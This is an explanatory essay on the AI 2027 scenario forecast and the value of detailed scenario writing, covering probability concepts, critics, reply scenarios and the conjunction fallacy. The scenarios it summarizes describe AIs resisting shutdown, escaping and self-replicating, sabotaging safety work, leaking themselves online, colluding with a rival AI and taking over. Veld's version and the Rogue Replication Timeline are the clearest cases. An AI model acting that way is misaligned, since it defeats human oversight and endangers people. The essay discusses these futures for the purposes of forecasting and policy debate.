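# Month-by-month AI scenario forecasts: objections to the method and the case for it

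## AI 2027 and the kind of forecast it makes

*AI 2027* is a story, with specific dates, about how artificial intelligence might overtake people at every kind of mental work within about three years. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published it online on 3 April 2025. Readers have argued ever since about whether AI will advance that fast. They have also argued about whether a detailed story, with months and dollar figures in it, is a sensible way to forecast anything, and about what such a story commits its writers to.

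Five people wrote AI 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, worked at OpenAI until 2024. In 2021 he wrote a shorter scenario covering the years to 2026, which the team thinks held up well. Eli Lifland ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard. Thomas Larsen came from AI safety research and policy advocacy, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, covered computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them readable.

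Work on *AI 2027* began in early 2024. In the PDF edition, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say they wrote the scenario's first few months, asked themselves what would happen next, wrote that, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again, many times. While drafting, they also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play out the development of advanced AI, and collected comments from more than a hundred people.

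### The plot

The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company a few months ahead of its rivals. In 2025 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) are impressive but unreliable. By early 2026 OpenBrain's AIs are speeding up its research on algorithms by 50%, and the company uses each new model to help build the next. China steals OpenBrain's best model in February 2027. In March a model named Agent-3 takes over the coding, and by September its successor, Agent-4, does AI research better than any human and has acquired goals that nobody at the company intended. Researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their safety work, a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using the model. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending OpenBrain keeps using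 Agent-4, AI surpasses the best humans at every cognitive task by December 2027, and in 2030 the AIs, which by then run nearly everything, kill almost all humans with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending the company switches to a safer way of building AI, its later models share human aims, and people stay in control.

### What the document contains

AI 2027 moves in steps of several months up to the end of 2026, then month by month through 2027, then year by year. A panel to the right of the text shows figures for the state of the world at each point in the story. Other numbers appear in graphics and footnotes, and many are specific enough to check later. For 2026, the scenario puts OpenBrain's revenue at $35 billion and the peak power draw of the world's AI computers at 38 gigawatts. Kokotajlo and colleagues also predict that in mid-2025 agents will score 65% on OSWorld, a test of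 basic computer tasks on which a typical skilled non-expert scores 70%.

Five supplementary forecasts, collected on the AI Futures Project's *Research* page, support the story. They cover computing power, when AI can take over coding, how fast progress goes after that, what goals AIs might end up with, and how secure AI companies are. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander regretted that many people had missed these forecasts, which Alexander believes turn a "cool story" into a research-backed contribution to the debate.

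The AI 2027 team built only some of its models before writing the story, as Lifland explained in an August 2026 interview with the AI safety podcast AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. The figures for computing power came early, and the team carried them, along with the list of possible AI goals, more or less directly into the narrative. The two forecasts about dates and speed came later, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a great deal of rewriting. They influenced the spacing of events, but mostly they set out the reasoning behind a timetable the team had already adopted.

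The two endings of AI 2027 don't have the same standing. The AI Futures Project based the race ending, in which the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, on what seemed most plausible to the team. For the slowdown ending, the team returned to the same branch point and asked what would most likely leave humans in control. The team says it does not recommend this ending as a plan. Lifland gave AXRP several reasons for including it, among them a worry that a single ending would make the team look more confident than it was.

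### What the authors were aiming at

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked Lifland whether readers should take the story as plausible, as most likely or as the median outcome. Lifland answered that the team wanted it "as plausible as possible while containing the level of detail that we had". Lifland said that a vague statement is more likely to be true than a specific one, but the team thought specific hypotheses were worth having even when a given one is improbable.

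On the large points (roughly when the transition comes, whether the AIs' goals go wrong, how far the government gets involved), AI 2027 was meant to describe what its team thought most likely. It also includes details that the team knew were individually unlikely. For example, the story gives the rogue AIs one particular set of goals, and Lifland recalled the team's probability for it as perhaps 10% or 20%.

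The AI Futures Project is not equally confident in every part of *AI 2027*. The narrative rarely marks which sentences its authors are confident in, though some boxes beside it help. In one, the AI Futures Project explains that the account of 2025 and 2026 relies on extending existing trends, and that the later part is much less certain because by then AI has begun to speed up its own development. The authors call the pace of 2027 roughly their median guess, but think the actual pace could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster. They say April 2027 is the last point in the story that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction.

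### Three products that readers confuse

A probability forecast spreads belief over all the possible outcomes. *Timelines Forecast*, the supplement by Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), does this for the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that does any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. It gives probabilities for dates, without a story of how events unfold. Lifland's middle estimate was 2030, with an 80% chance that the true date falls between 2026 and some time after 2050. Jurkovic's was 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2040. Three professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch gave a combined estimate of 2033.

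Planning scenarios are different because they describe possible futures, such as an oil embargo, without predicting them. Herman Kahn developed them in the 1950s at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the US military, as stories written as if by people in the future. Pierre Wack took the technique to the oil company Royal Dutch Shell in 1971. In the version Shell made famous, planners draft seven to nine short sketches of the future and reduce them to two or three full scenarios. They choose futures that are possible and uncomfortable, and usually attach no probabilities, partly because managers who see probabilities may be tempted to prepare only for the most likely case.

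A scenario forecast takes the form of a planning scenario but makes a stronger claim, because its authors offer its single story as roughly their best guess of what will happen. *AI 2027* is clearly a scenario forecast, since the AI Futures Project writes in the foreword, "Our goal is predictive accuracy." People understandably confuse it with planning scenarios and probability forecasts. The foreword also compares the project to the US military gaming out a conflict over Taiwan, which is planning in Kahn's sense. The two endings resemble a small set of Shell scenarios, and the supplements are in fact probability forecasts.

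The confusion matters because each product should be judged by a different test. A probability forecaster does well if events she rates at 20% happen about a fifth of the time. Planners do well if their organisation copes with whatever happens, even a future nobody sketched. The test for a scenario forecast is less clear, because a story this detailed is certain to be wrong somewhere and somebody has to judge which errors count.

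### Median, mode and conditional probability

Most of the dispute over dates turns on a few terms from statistics, and a made-up example is enough to fix them. Suppose a forecaster spreads her belief about the arrival of some AI milestone like this:

| Year | Chance that it arrives in this period | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 20% | 25% |
| 2028 | 15% | 40% |
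| 2029 | 12% | 52% |
| 2030 | 8% | 60% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% (4% a year) | 80% |
| Later or never | 20% | |

The mode is the single most likely year, here 2027. The median is the date by which she gives the milestone a 50% chance of having arrived, here late 2029. Both describe the same beliefs, so she can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while thinking there is a 75% chance that the milestone comes later or never.

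The median is the 50th percentile. Her 25th percentile is the end of 2027, meaning she gives a 25% chance of arrival by then, and her 80th is the end of 2035. An "80% interval" normally runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th.

Conditional probability is the chance of one thing given that another holds. If 2027 ends and nothing has happened, the 25% she had placed on 2026 and 2027 is ruled out, leaving 75%. Her chance for 2028 is then 15 divided by 75, or 20%, up from 15%.

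The authors' actual estimates are skewed in the same way. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a later forecast from December of that year, Lifland's 10th percentile for the full automation of coding was mid-2027, his median was mid-2032 and his 90th percentile was 2085. The median is five years after the 10th percentile, but the 90th is more than fifty years after the median. The event can be only a few years early but could be decades late, which makes the median later than the mode. When *AI 2027* appeared, the authors' modal year was 2027, but their medians for human-level AI were 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

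In Astral Codex Ten's launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested that people think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". The percentile refers to speed, so the scenario is faster than about 80% of the possibilities, and its arrival date is near the 20th percentile, counting from the earliest.

### The milestones

*AI 2027* tracks progress by a sequence of milestones in AI ability. Most concern AI research, because its authors expect AI to speed up its own development before it transforms anything else. They call the progress from the superhuman coder to superintelligence the "takeoff". *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines the milestones and estimates how long the takeoff lasts. The estimates assume that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as in the scenario, and that the computing power used for training does not grow afterwards.

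| Milestone | Definition | Date in the race ending | Median and 80% interval, given a coder in March 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | With 5% of its computing power, the company can run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best coder | March 2027 | (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same advantages in speed and numbers, for the whole job of the best human AI researcher | August 2027 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) |
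| Superintelligent AI researcher | Beats the company's best researcher by twice the margin by which that person beats its median researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) |
| Superintelligence | The same twofold margin over the best human professionals, at every cognitive task | December 2027 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) |

The last column shows how fast things might go if the coder arrives on time, but not how likely that is. The interval for superintelligence spans more than seventy years, but the story places the event in a particular month, four months before the authors' median.

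The authors later changed some of the terms. Since December 2025 they have mostly forecast an "automated coder", which can replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes this more simply as the point at which the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The automated coder is a somewhat weaker standard than the superhuman coder, which requires thirtyfold speed and numbers, so forecasts for the two are close but not interchangeable. People use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) in many senses, but the AI Futures Project uses it to mean an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

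### The positions

Kokotajlo and his coauthors argue that a concrete story shows assumptions that a probability alone would leave hidden, and gives people who disagree something definite to criticize. Some critics answer that each added detail makes the whole story less probable but easier to believe. Others object to false precision, saying that the dates and figures are more exact than the evidence supports. Another objection is that a writer who always chooses the most likely next step will leave out the delays that real projects run into, so the story will reach its end too early. Some critics also say that "2027" in the title misled the public about what the authors expected. The authors reply that they were never confident of that year and made their uncertainty clear. Some people want several stories instead of one, and others would prefer only the probability distribution.

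## The authors' case for writing a concrete story

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. Other people can dispute little besides the number, because she hasn't said how AGI will happen. She might be picturing one company pulling ahead in secret, or a dozen companies selling similar products. To turn her forecast into a story, she has to make choices like this one, and others can then object to each choice separately. Here are some of the choices in *AI 2027*, alongside alternatives compatible with the same 50% forecast.

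| What "50% by 2030" leaves open | The choice in AI 2027 | Another choice |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds it | One American company, with the others 3–9 months behind | Several companies within weeks of each other |
| How much AI speeds up research on algorithms | 1.5 times in early 2026, 3 times in January 2027, 50 times with Agent-4 | Never more than about twice, because computing power for experiments runs short |
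| What governments do | No meaningful regulation, then a hurried oversight committee in October 2027 | A treaty before any AI can automate coding |
| What the AI wants | To keep doing AI research, gain influence and avoid shutdown | What its developers intended |

The main argument for the format is that it makes forecasts concrete. The AI Futures Project complains in its foreword that claims about the future are often "frustratingly vague", and argues that describing the whole scenario leads forecasters to notice questions and connections they had missed. Lifland told AXRP that plenty of people were predicting some sort of AI takeover without working out what one would look like. The argument doesn't require the story to be probable, and Kokotajlo acknowledges that this one is not.

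A dispute over the second row of the table is an example. The team had estimated that getting from a superhuman coder to full superintelligence would take about a hundred years of human research, and that AI help would cut this to about a year. Steve Newman, one of several critics whom the AI Futures Project answered a few weeks after publication, called this a bet against Amdahl's law, a computing rule that the part of a job you can't speed up limits the speed of the whole. If 2% of the research stayed at human pace, the whole could go at most 50 times faster, however fast the rest went. The team endorsed a reply by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. He argued that once AI does every part of the job better than the best human, no part has to stay at human pace, and the serious bottleneck is computing power for experiments. The disagreement therefore came down to whether better-chosen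 experiments can make up for a shortage of computing power, a question Newman and Greenblatt would not have reached by arguing about whether 50% was too high.

### What the writers say they learned

Kokotajlo also recommends writing scenarios as a way to find things out, and he gave examples in *forecasts vs. fiction* (2025), an interview by the journalist Jasmine Sun. Writing his 2021 scenario year by year made him consider what chatbots would say when asked about their feelings. He guessed that companies would train them to repeat a dull party line and that users would then demand more personality. While writing a private scenario at OpenAI, he realised that companies a couple of months behind the leader would suddenly have a reason to call for safety regulation.

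His favourite example came from one of the team's war games, in which a player asked whether very capable AIs could build a lie detector that works on humans. If they could, the American and Chinese presidents could test each other's officials every day, which would make a treaty much easier to trust. In the game, the American president also used the device to check his own people's loyalty, and the results led to a coup and a countercoup. Nobody knows whether such a machine is feasible, but the team had not considered it before the game.

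Some of the lessons come from combining two assumptions. In a post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander listed what he had changed his mind about, including open-source AI, which some people hope will stop any single company from becoming too powerful. In the scenario, the leading companies are a year or two ahead of the best open models, and the intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) takes a year or two. By the time the leaders pass human level, the open models are only somewhat better than the best AIs of 2025, and too weak to act as a check. This result depends on both assumptions, and it would not hold if the intelligence explosion lasted a decade. After working on the story, Alexander remained sceptical of how quickly its superintelligent AIs automate the physical economy.

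The most interesting case is an ending that the team couldn't write. In the published slowdown ending, the company gives up a few months of its lead, which turns out to be enough time to solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI to have the goals its developers intend. The team didn't want to rely on that, and Lifland told AXRP that they tried for some time to write a good ending that would still work if two or three months were not enough. They struggled to produce anything that seemed realistic, because a longer pause needed geopolitical assumptions that they found very hard to justify. Lifland agreed with Filan that humanity gets luckier than it should in the published ending.

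A team's failure to imagine something is fairly weak evidence that it can't happen, particularly when the members share most of their views. The starting point also accounted for much of the failure. The AI Futures Project notes that the second ending was harder to write because it had to reach a good outcome from "a rather difficult situation", with a misaligned AI already running much of the company and a Chinese rival two months behind. The failure does support a narrower conclusion, that people who wait until that point to look for a long pause may not find one. The team wouldn't have learned this from a bare estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

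The team didn't know what an advanced AI would want, so they wrote out a range of hypotheses and made themselves pick one, which Lifland remembers putting at only 10% or 20%. In it, the AI comes to value knowledge, influence and other broadly useful things for their own sake. The AI Futures Project suggests a mechanism. At first the AI gathers resources to be a better assistant. Working back to that reason every time uses computation, so training gradually removes the step and leaves the habit. This is specific enough for a critic to question whether training really does that.

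Writing the scenario seems to have done very little to test the larger question of whether the AI would be misaligned at all. Lifland said that misalignment was the team's median view before they started writing and that such views are hard to change. He also said he was generally confused about how likely alignment is to go well. The team had a quantitative model for the speed of takeoff but nothing comparable for misalignment, although the difference between the two endings depends on whether the AI is misaligned.

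### The tabletop exercises

The team has run its exercise more than 30 times, with AI company researchers, congressional staffers and journalists among the players. In each four-hour session, 8 to 14 people play governments, companies and AIs. The session begins in April 2027 in the story, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy.

The AI Futures Project starts its games there because it trusts the story only up to that point. Until then, it argues, governments are unlikely to intervene in a major way, no AI company is likely to have security good enough to keep China out, and the race seems to be tightening. After that, governments will start to consider extreme moves, and many more outcomes become possible. Most games end with superintelligence, and all include cyberattacks. The AI follows human intentions in some games but not in others, China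 sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games have escalated to a third world war.

The exercises help find moves that a small group of writers wouldn't think of. Because every player follows the incentives of a role, the exercises also make it harder to write a character who conveniently does nothing. They can't show whether a superhuman coder will exist in April 2027, because the organisers give the players that as a premise. And if the same opening can lead to safe AI or to world war, the exercises offer little support for the particular path that AI 2027 follows after April.

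### Scenario scrutiny

In October 2025 the AI Futures Project extended the argument from forecasts to policies. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes that anyone with a plan for handling advanced AI test it by trying to write a plausible story in which the plan makes the world better. The team thinks many plans fail this test.

It describes several weaknesses that the test can reveal. One is the applause light, a proposal that only appeals to values nobody opposes. Someone who proposes "democratic, multinational development of AGI" may have no idea what it would look like in practice. Another is the bad analogy, such as treating AGI like earlier kinds of automation and concluding that governments should retrain the workers who lose their jobs. Anyone who writes that story out has to say which jobs the workers retrain for, and what happens when AI can do those too. People also set goals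 without asking what happens after they reach them. The essayist Gwern imagines America beating China to AGI by a year and asks, "Then what?" Does America sabotage the Chinese programme, license the technology, or just enjoy the economic growth until China catches up?

Other plans depend on somebody failing to act in their own interest. A person who proposes a treaty may forget that countries which would otherwise be racing will look for ways out of it. The recommended check is to ask at each step whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already done whatever serves it best given what the others are doing. (A reader replied under the post that this is a poor guide to leaders who act on ego or whim. The team had conceded in a footnote that actors don't always behave optimally, but thinks a scenario should then explain why.)

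The test can also catch parts of a plan that don't fit together, as the team found with its next scenario, which became *AI 2040*. It wanted the United States and China to agree to pause before either had a superhuman coder, but noticed that a robust agreement would need technology for verifying compliance, much of which did not exist. Earlier in the story, the team added a crash programme to develop that technology. It also moved verification up its list of real policy priorities.

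The last weakness is that a plan may miss the main problem. The worked example is a liability law, which makes AI developers pay for the harm their systems cause. In the autumn of 2027 in AI 2027, OpenBrain is using Agent-4 to do research 50 times faster and doesn't know whether Agent-4 is aligned. The company may lose control of the AI if it carries on, but China may take the lead if it stops. A liability law may have prevented some risky public releases earlier on, but it is hard to see what it contributes now. The harm hasn't happened yet, and if the worst does happen there may be no court left to award damages, so the company makes the same decision it would have made without the law.

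But suppose the main danger is a criminal who uses a publicly available model to attack a power grid. The courts still function afterwards and the developer has to pay damages. That prospect gives it a reason to build in better safeguards, so the same law passes the test. The result therefore depends on the scenario as much as on the policy, and whoever picks the scenario has a good deal of control over it. The AI Futures Project accepts this, and replies that at least people can then argue about which future is more plausible. It also says the test works best on "grand plan" proposals. For a policy meant to help only a bit, it suggests asking how much you had to change your usual picture of the future before the policy made a difference.

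The team compares a passing scenario to the blueprint a construction firm submits with its bid, which is reasonable to demand but not enough to win the contract. It also lists drawbacks. Scenarios take longer to read than a list of principles, and they follow one path without showing which parts the writer is sure of, since a sentence like "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI" is awkward in a story. A writer may become more confident while still being confused about whatever the story skipped. The team thinks the biggest risk is probably anchoring, where people plan for the one future they have written down, and says a policy should work in many others too.

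### Bets, bounties and a large audience

The authors also chose to write a story because they wanted other people to answer it with stories of their own and because they wanted a lot of readers.

To encourage the first, the AI Futures Project offered $100 to anyone who found an error, at least $250 for changing the team's mind on a forecast important enough to alter the story substantially, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. It also invited people who disagreed to bet, and within a few weeks it had confirmed two bets. Diego Basch bet $100, at even odds, that no superhuman coder would exist by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit bet $800 against the team's $100 that AI 2027 would turn out less accurate, as of April 2028, than Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario. At those odds, the team profits on average only if its chance of winning is better than one in nine. The team member who wrote up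 the bet thought it was "basically giving money away" to Kulveit.

Most of the bets people offered came down to whether there would be an intelligence explosion in 2027 or 2028, a question that a simple probability would have answered. The team asked instead for bets on what would happen if an explosion did come, since those would test the rest of the story. The focus on the date is a bit awkward for the argument that concreteness lets people dispute each assumption separately.

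Nearly a million people visited the AI 2027 website in the first few weeks. Lifland told AXRP that the response was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He thinks people are more likely to finish a story than an abstract argument, and that a story makes the danger feel more pressing. He also suspects that people who came to AI safety through AI 2027 have a clearer picture of the threat than those who came another way.

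He may be right, but an equally vivid story built on bad assumptions could have found the same audience, so the figures show that the format communicates well, not that the forecast is accurate. Kokotajlo answers that AI 2027 was written to predict, unlike most fiction, which is written to entertain or to prove a point. He told Sun he worries that AI companies will use the scenario in investor pitches or cite it as a reason to cut corners on safety. He expects this to make little difference, since the companies would find some other justification for what they already want to do, and he thinks the benefit of a better informed public is much larger. It's a little convenient to expect a big effect on the public and a small one on the companies, though he did say the worry keeps him up at night.

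### Would a list do as well?

The obvious alternative to a story is a list of assumptions, or a diagram showing which assumptions depend on which. Either would be shorter and could include a probability for each assumption, and readers would be unlikely to mistake it for a claim to know the future.

Some of the evidence favours the list. Newman's objection about bottlenecks came from reading the *Takeoff Forecast*, and he could have made it even if the story had never existed. Taylor Gordon Lunt, a programmer, did much the same in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, tracing the step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher back to four possibilities. The team had given them probabilities of 15%, 25%, 30% and 30%, and estimated that they would take human researchers zero, two, five and five years respectively. Lunt complains that these are gut feelings, which readers of the front page would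 take for something better supported. Whether or not that complaint is fair, Lunt found the assumptions in a supplement to the story. The team also listed possible goals for the AI before choosing one for the plot.

The story works better than a diagram where order and timing matter. An arrow from "verification technology" to "treaty" would show that the treaty depends on the technology, but not that the technology arrives too late. To show that, somebody would have to add how long each step takes, which would make the diagram nearly a timeline. Alexander's point about open-source models also depends on durations. In addition, people list only the assumptions they know they are making, and asking what happens next, month after month, is a way to find the others.

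None of that requires calendar dates. A writer could number the months from the first superhuman coder and find the same gaps. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the AI Futures Project more or less concedes this about a rival scenario also set in 2027. The project says many of the scenario's dynamics would unfold similarly in 2030 or 2035, because they depend more on the speed of takeoff than on when it starts.

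Putting dates in a scenario lets people check later who was right. Kokotajlo described to Sun an event at which people had three hours to write a scenario, after which the organisers taped all the scenarios to a wall, ordered from fast to slow. Two writers could then see, for example, that they agreed about the next three years and diverged when one expected an intelligence explosion and the other expected AI to transform the economy gradually. With dates on both scenarios, they would also know when to check. But a list of dated predictions can be checked too, without a story. Lunt's reply to AI 2027 lists about twenty predictions for the end of 2027, including that AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself and that no Chinese spies will have stolen a model.

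### Assumptions the plot can hide

In a story, assumptions can also look like narrative choices. The AI Futures Project says it invented OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real company. That explains the name, but a reader could easily miss that one company having a clear lead is part of the forecast. Even Filan, who had prepared for the interview, had to ask whether the scenario has a single leading company because one is easier to follow than two.

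Lifland told AXRP that it matters a good deal whether one company leads or several are close. With several close together, the public would probably see new models sooner, the companies would be racing each other as well as China, and power might be less likely to end up in a few hands. The team had settled on one leader in early 2024, when OpenAI seemed to be ahead. By publication the race looked closer, but they kept the single leader because changing it would have affected the whole scenario. Lifland now thinks a close race is more likely, and that they could have foreseen this. In a list, they could have made the change by editing one line. But the difficulty of changing it in the story shows how much else depended on it, which a list might not have made obvious.

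In *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, Max Harms called the scenario "really impressive" but objected that the team had been too quick to assume a single leading company. In the comments, one of the scenario's writers agreed that the race had turned out closer than expected and said this counted against that part of the story, but still thought one company could regain a lead of a couple of months within a few years.

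Another reader, Wei Dai, asked why Agent-4 lets the company cut off its shared memory without resisting, when it could surely tell that it had been caught. Kokotajlo replied that this was a good objection, which he had thought of before publication, but that he had decided not to change the story. One of his several possible explanations was that an AI brilliant at research might be poor at office politics. The AI Futures Project published the exchange, but someone who had read only the slowdown ending would not know that its author had doubts about the scene.

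An assumption that governs the whole plot is harder to notice because no single scene states it. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, challenged one such assumption in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He set aside the dates and the question of whether superintelligent AI is dangerous by default, and argued that the scenario "implicitly assumes" that the leading AI's abilities rise rapidly until it has godlike economic and destructive powers.

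### The scenarios people wrote in reply

Efforts to get other people to write scenarios have had modest results. Kokotajlo told Sun that the team's contest drew about 15 entries, most of them poor. In one, life carries on as normal until a superintelligence suddenly hacks its way out of a data centre and takes over. In another, the Pope gives a speech and the world moves to global governance. The three scenarios that the team gave as examples of the standard it wanted, including *A History of the Future*, were all written before AI 2027 came out. In August 2026 Lifland told AXRP that there had been few high-quality works building on AI 2027, considering how much attention it had received, and that the alternative scenarios weren't as exciting as the team had hoped.

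A few of them did pick out an assumption and show what depended on it. In *An Optimistic 2027 Timeline*, by a writer called Yitzi, a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest slow the growth of computing power and push the intelligence explosion into the next decade. AI 2027 has no such interruptions. The AI Futures Project agreed that shocks like these are partly why its median dates were later than the story's.

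The *Rogue Replication Timeline*, by a blogger, diverges from the original scenario in mid-2026 because it expects AIs to escape human control and copy themselves across rented computers. It includes its own supporting forecasts and predicts roughly 100,000 rogue copies by November 2026 and a million by April 2027, with 70% of the early ones simply trying to make money. In its story, the constant trouble they cause pushes the great powers to cooperate sooner, and the world ends up divided into two balanced halves instead of under American dominance. The *AI 2027 Response* disputes a much later event, the deal in which the American and Chinese AIs jointly build a successor that serves both their goals. It argues that an AI's values may be so entangled with the rest of its design that nobody can transfer them to another system, in which case the two AIs might prefer to fight, or to gamble on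 which of them survives.

The most systematic reply came from Steven Veld, who wrote a scenario about competing AIs during a research training programme, with help from the AI Futures Project. Veld's two main changes were to give OpenBrain two American competitors only a month behind it and to have Agent-4 resist being shut down. The dates stay the same because changing too much at once "would muddy the analysis", as the AI Futures Project explains. In Veld's version, Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and forms an alliance with China's leading AI. After the American government orders its shutdown, it leaks itself onto the internet and offers its services to dozens of other countries. Veld also made alignment slightly easier, the American government somewhat more competent and the AIs' powers of persuasion more important, so the experiment isn't perfectly clean. Still, readers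 can compare the two scenarios and see roughly how having a single leading company affected the original plot. Veld's scenario appeared in early 2026, about two years after the team had settled on a single leading company.

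## The objection that each added detail makes a story less probable

The details in AI 2027 make it easy to argue with, but they also make it less likely to come true. In the story, China steals an American AI model in February 2027. That prediction could be wrong about the theft, the thief or the month, whereas "AI will cause tension between countries" is hard to get wrong. A conjunction, which is a claim that several things are all true, can never be more probable than any one of them.

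### Multiplying the steps

To find the probability of a whole chain of events, you multiply the probability of the first by that of the second given the first, then by that of the third given the first two, and so on:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Suppose a story has ten developments, each 80% likely once the ones before it have happened. No single step looks doubtful, but the probability of the whole story is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. At 90% a step it is about 35%, and at 95% it is about 60%.

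| Chance of each step, given those before | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

The formula needs conditional probabilities, and people often multiply unconditional ones instead. That gives the right answer only if the steps are independent, meaning that one of them happening doesn't change the chances of the others. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI turns out to be good at speeding up AI research. If it is, each of ten developments has a 95% chance of happening, and if it isn't, each has a 25% chance. Somebody who doesn't know which is true will rate each development at 60%, and ten 60s multiplied together give 0.6%. But half the time AI is good at research, and then all ten developments happen 60% of the time. The correct answer is about 30%, fifty times higher. (Steps can also work against each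 other, and then multiplying gives too high a figure. A plot that needs a government to be alarmed in March and complacent in April would have this problem.)

People who argue about how probable AI 2027 is also tend to have different claims in mind. One is the exact story, which in the race ending includes the 6–4 vote and the biological weapons. Another is the gist, that AI takes over coding in about 2027, reaches superintelligence within a year or so, has goals nobody intended and ends up in control. The third is only the outcome, that AI ends up in control, at any date and by any path. The exact story is one version of the gist, and the gist is one way to reach the outcome, so the gist is at least as probable as the exact story, and the outcome is at least as probable as the gist.

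One person can assign very different probabilities to the three. Scott Alexander's description of the scenario as an 80th percentile fast one implies roughly a 20% chance that things happen that soon. The scenario's takeoff forecast gives about a 50% chance of superintelligence within 13 months of the superhuman coder. Suppose a reader accepts both figures, and adds 50% for the AI having the wrong goals and 60% for people then failing to stop it. Her probability for the gist is 20% × 50% × 50% × 60%, or 3%. Lifland put the chance of the particular goals that the story gives its AIs at perhaps 10% or 20%, which brings her total to about half a percent. Including the theft and the vote would lower it further.

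To estimate the chance of the outcome, she can ignore the dates. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that AI of this kind arrives this century, and a 50% chance that the takeoff is fast if it does. She gives AI a 30% chance of ending up in control after a fast takeoff, as before, and a 20% chance after a slow one, because people have longer to react. Her total is 80% × (50% × 30% + 50% × 20%), or 20%. She can consistently think that the scenario in AI 2027 almost certainly won't happen as written and that the outcome it warns about has a one in five chance.

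### Why detail makes a story more convincing

Experiments suggest that people often ignore this arithmetic when they read and judge a more detailed story to be more probable. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda to 142 undergraduates. She was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, had studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and had gone on anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students had to choose whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, 85% chose the feminist bank teller.

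This is the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge probability by resemblance, and Linda sounds more like a feminist bank teller than like a bank teller. Training in statistics made the error less common, but when people rated each statement on a scale, 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still rated the conjunction higher.

Their experiments on forecasts are closer to AI 2027. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, many of whom had used scenarios at work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The invasion made the event strictly less probable, but the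 group that read about it gave an average estimate more than three times as high. (The averages are geometric means, which keep a few large answers from dominating.)

| Who answered | Barer event | Estimate | More detailed event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | US and Soviet Union suspend relations | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and they suspend relations | 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls 30% | 0.36% |
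| 245 students | A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | A California earthquake causes a flood that drowns over 1,000 people | 3.1% |

In each pair, the added detail supplies a cause. AI 2027 constantly adds details of this kind, and they are most of what makes it readable. For example, the company has a leak because a whistleblower is worried about the sabotage.

Each pair of estimates shows that at least one group was wrong, but not which. The invasion may have made a rupture seem more likely than it was, or the other forecasters' 0.14% may have been too low because they had forgotten about Poland. Tversky and Kahneman allow for both possibilities. They also point out that they designed their problems to produce errors, so the results don't show how common such errors are in ordinary life.

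They thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome was feasible, but that using them as the main way to judge probabilities could be "highly misleading". Besides the conjunction fallacy, they worried that people judge an outcome that requires a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, to be more likely than an equally probable outcome that could happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan failing.

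### Is Linda really a mistake?

Psychologists have argued about this for decades. In everyday speech "probable" can mean plausible or credible, and someone who has just read a description of Linda may reasonably assume that it is relevant to the question. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, gave the problem to 18 students in Munich and then asked them to explain the word "probability" as if to someone with limited German. Fifteen of the 18 broke the conjunction rule, and only 7 of the group's 39 explanations were mathematical. Hertwig and Gigerenzer then asked 20 other students how many of 200 women like Linda were bank tellers and how many were both bank tellers and active feminists, and none of these students broke the rule.

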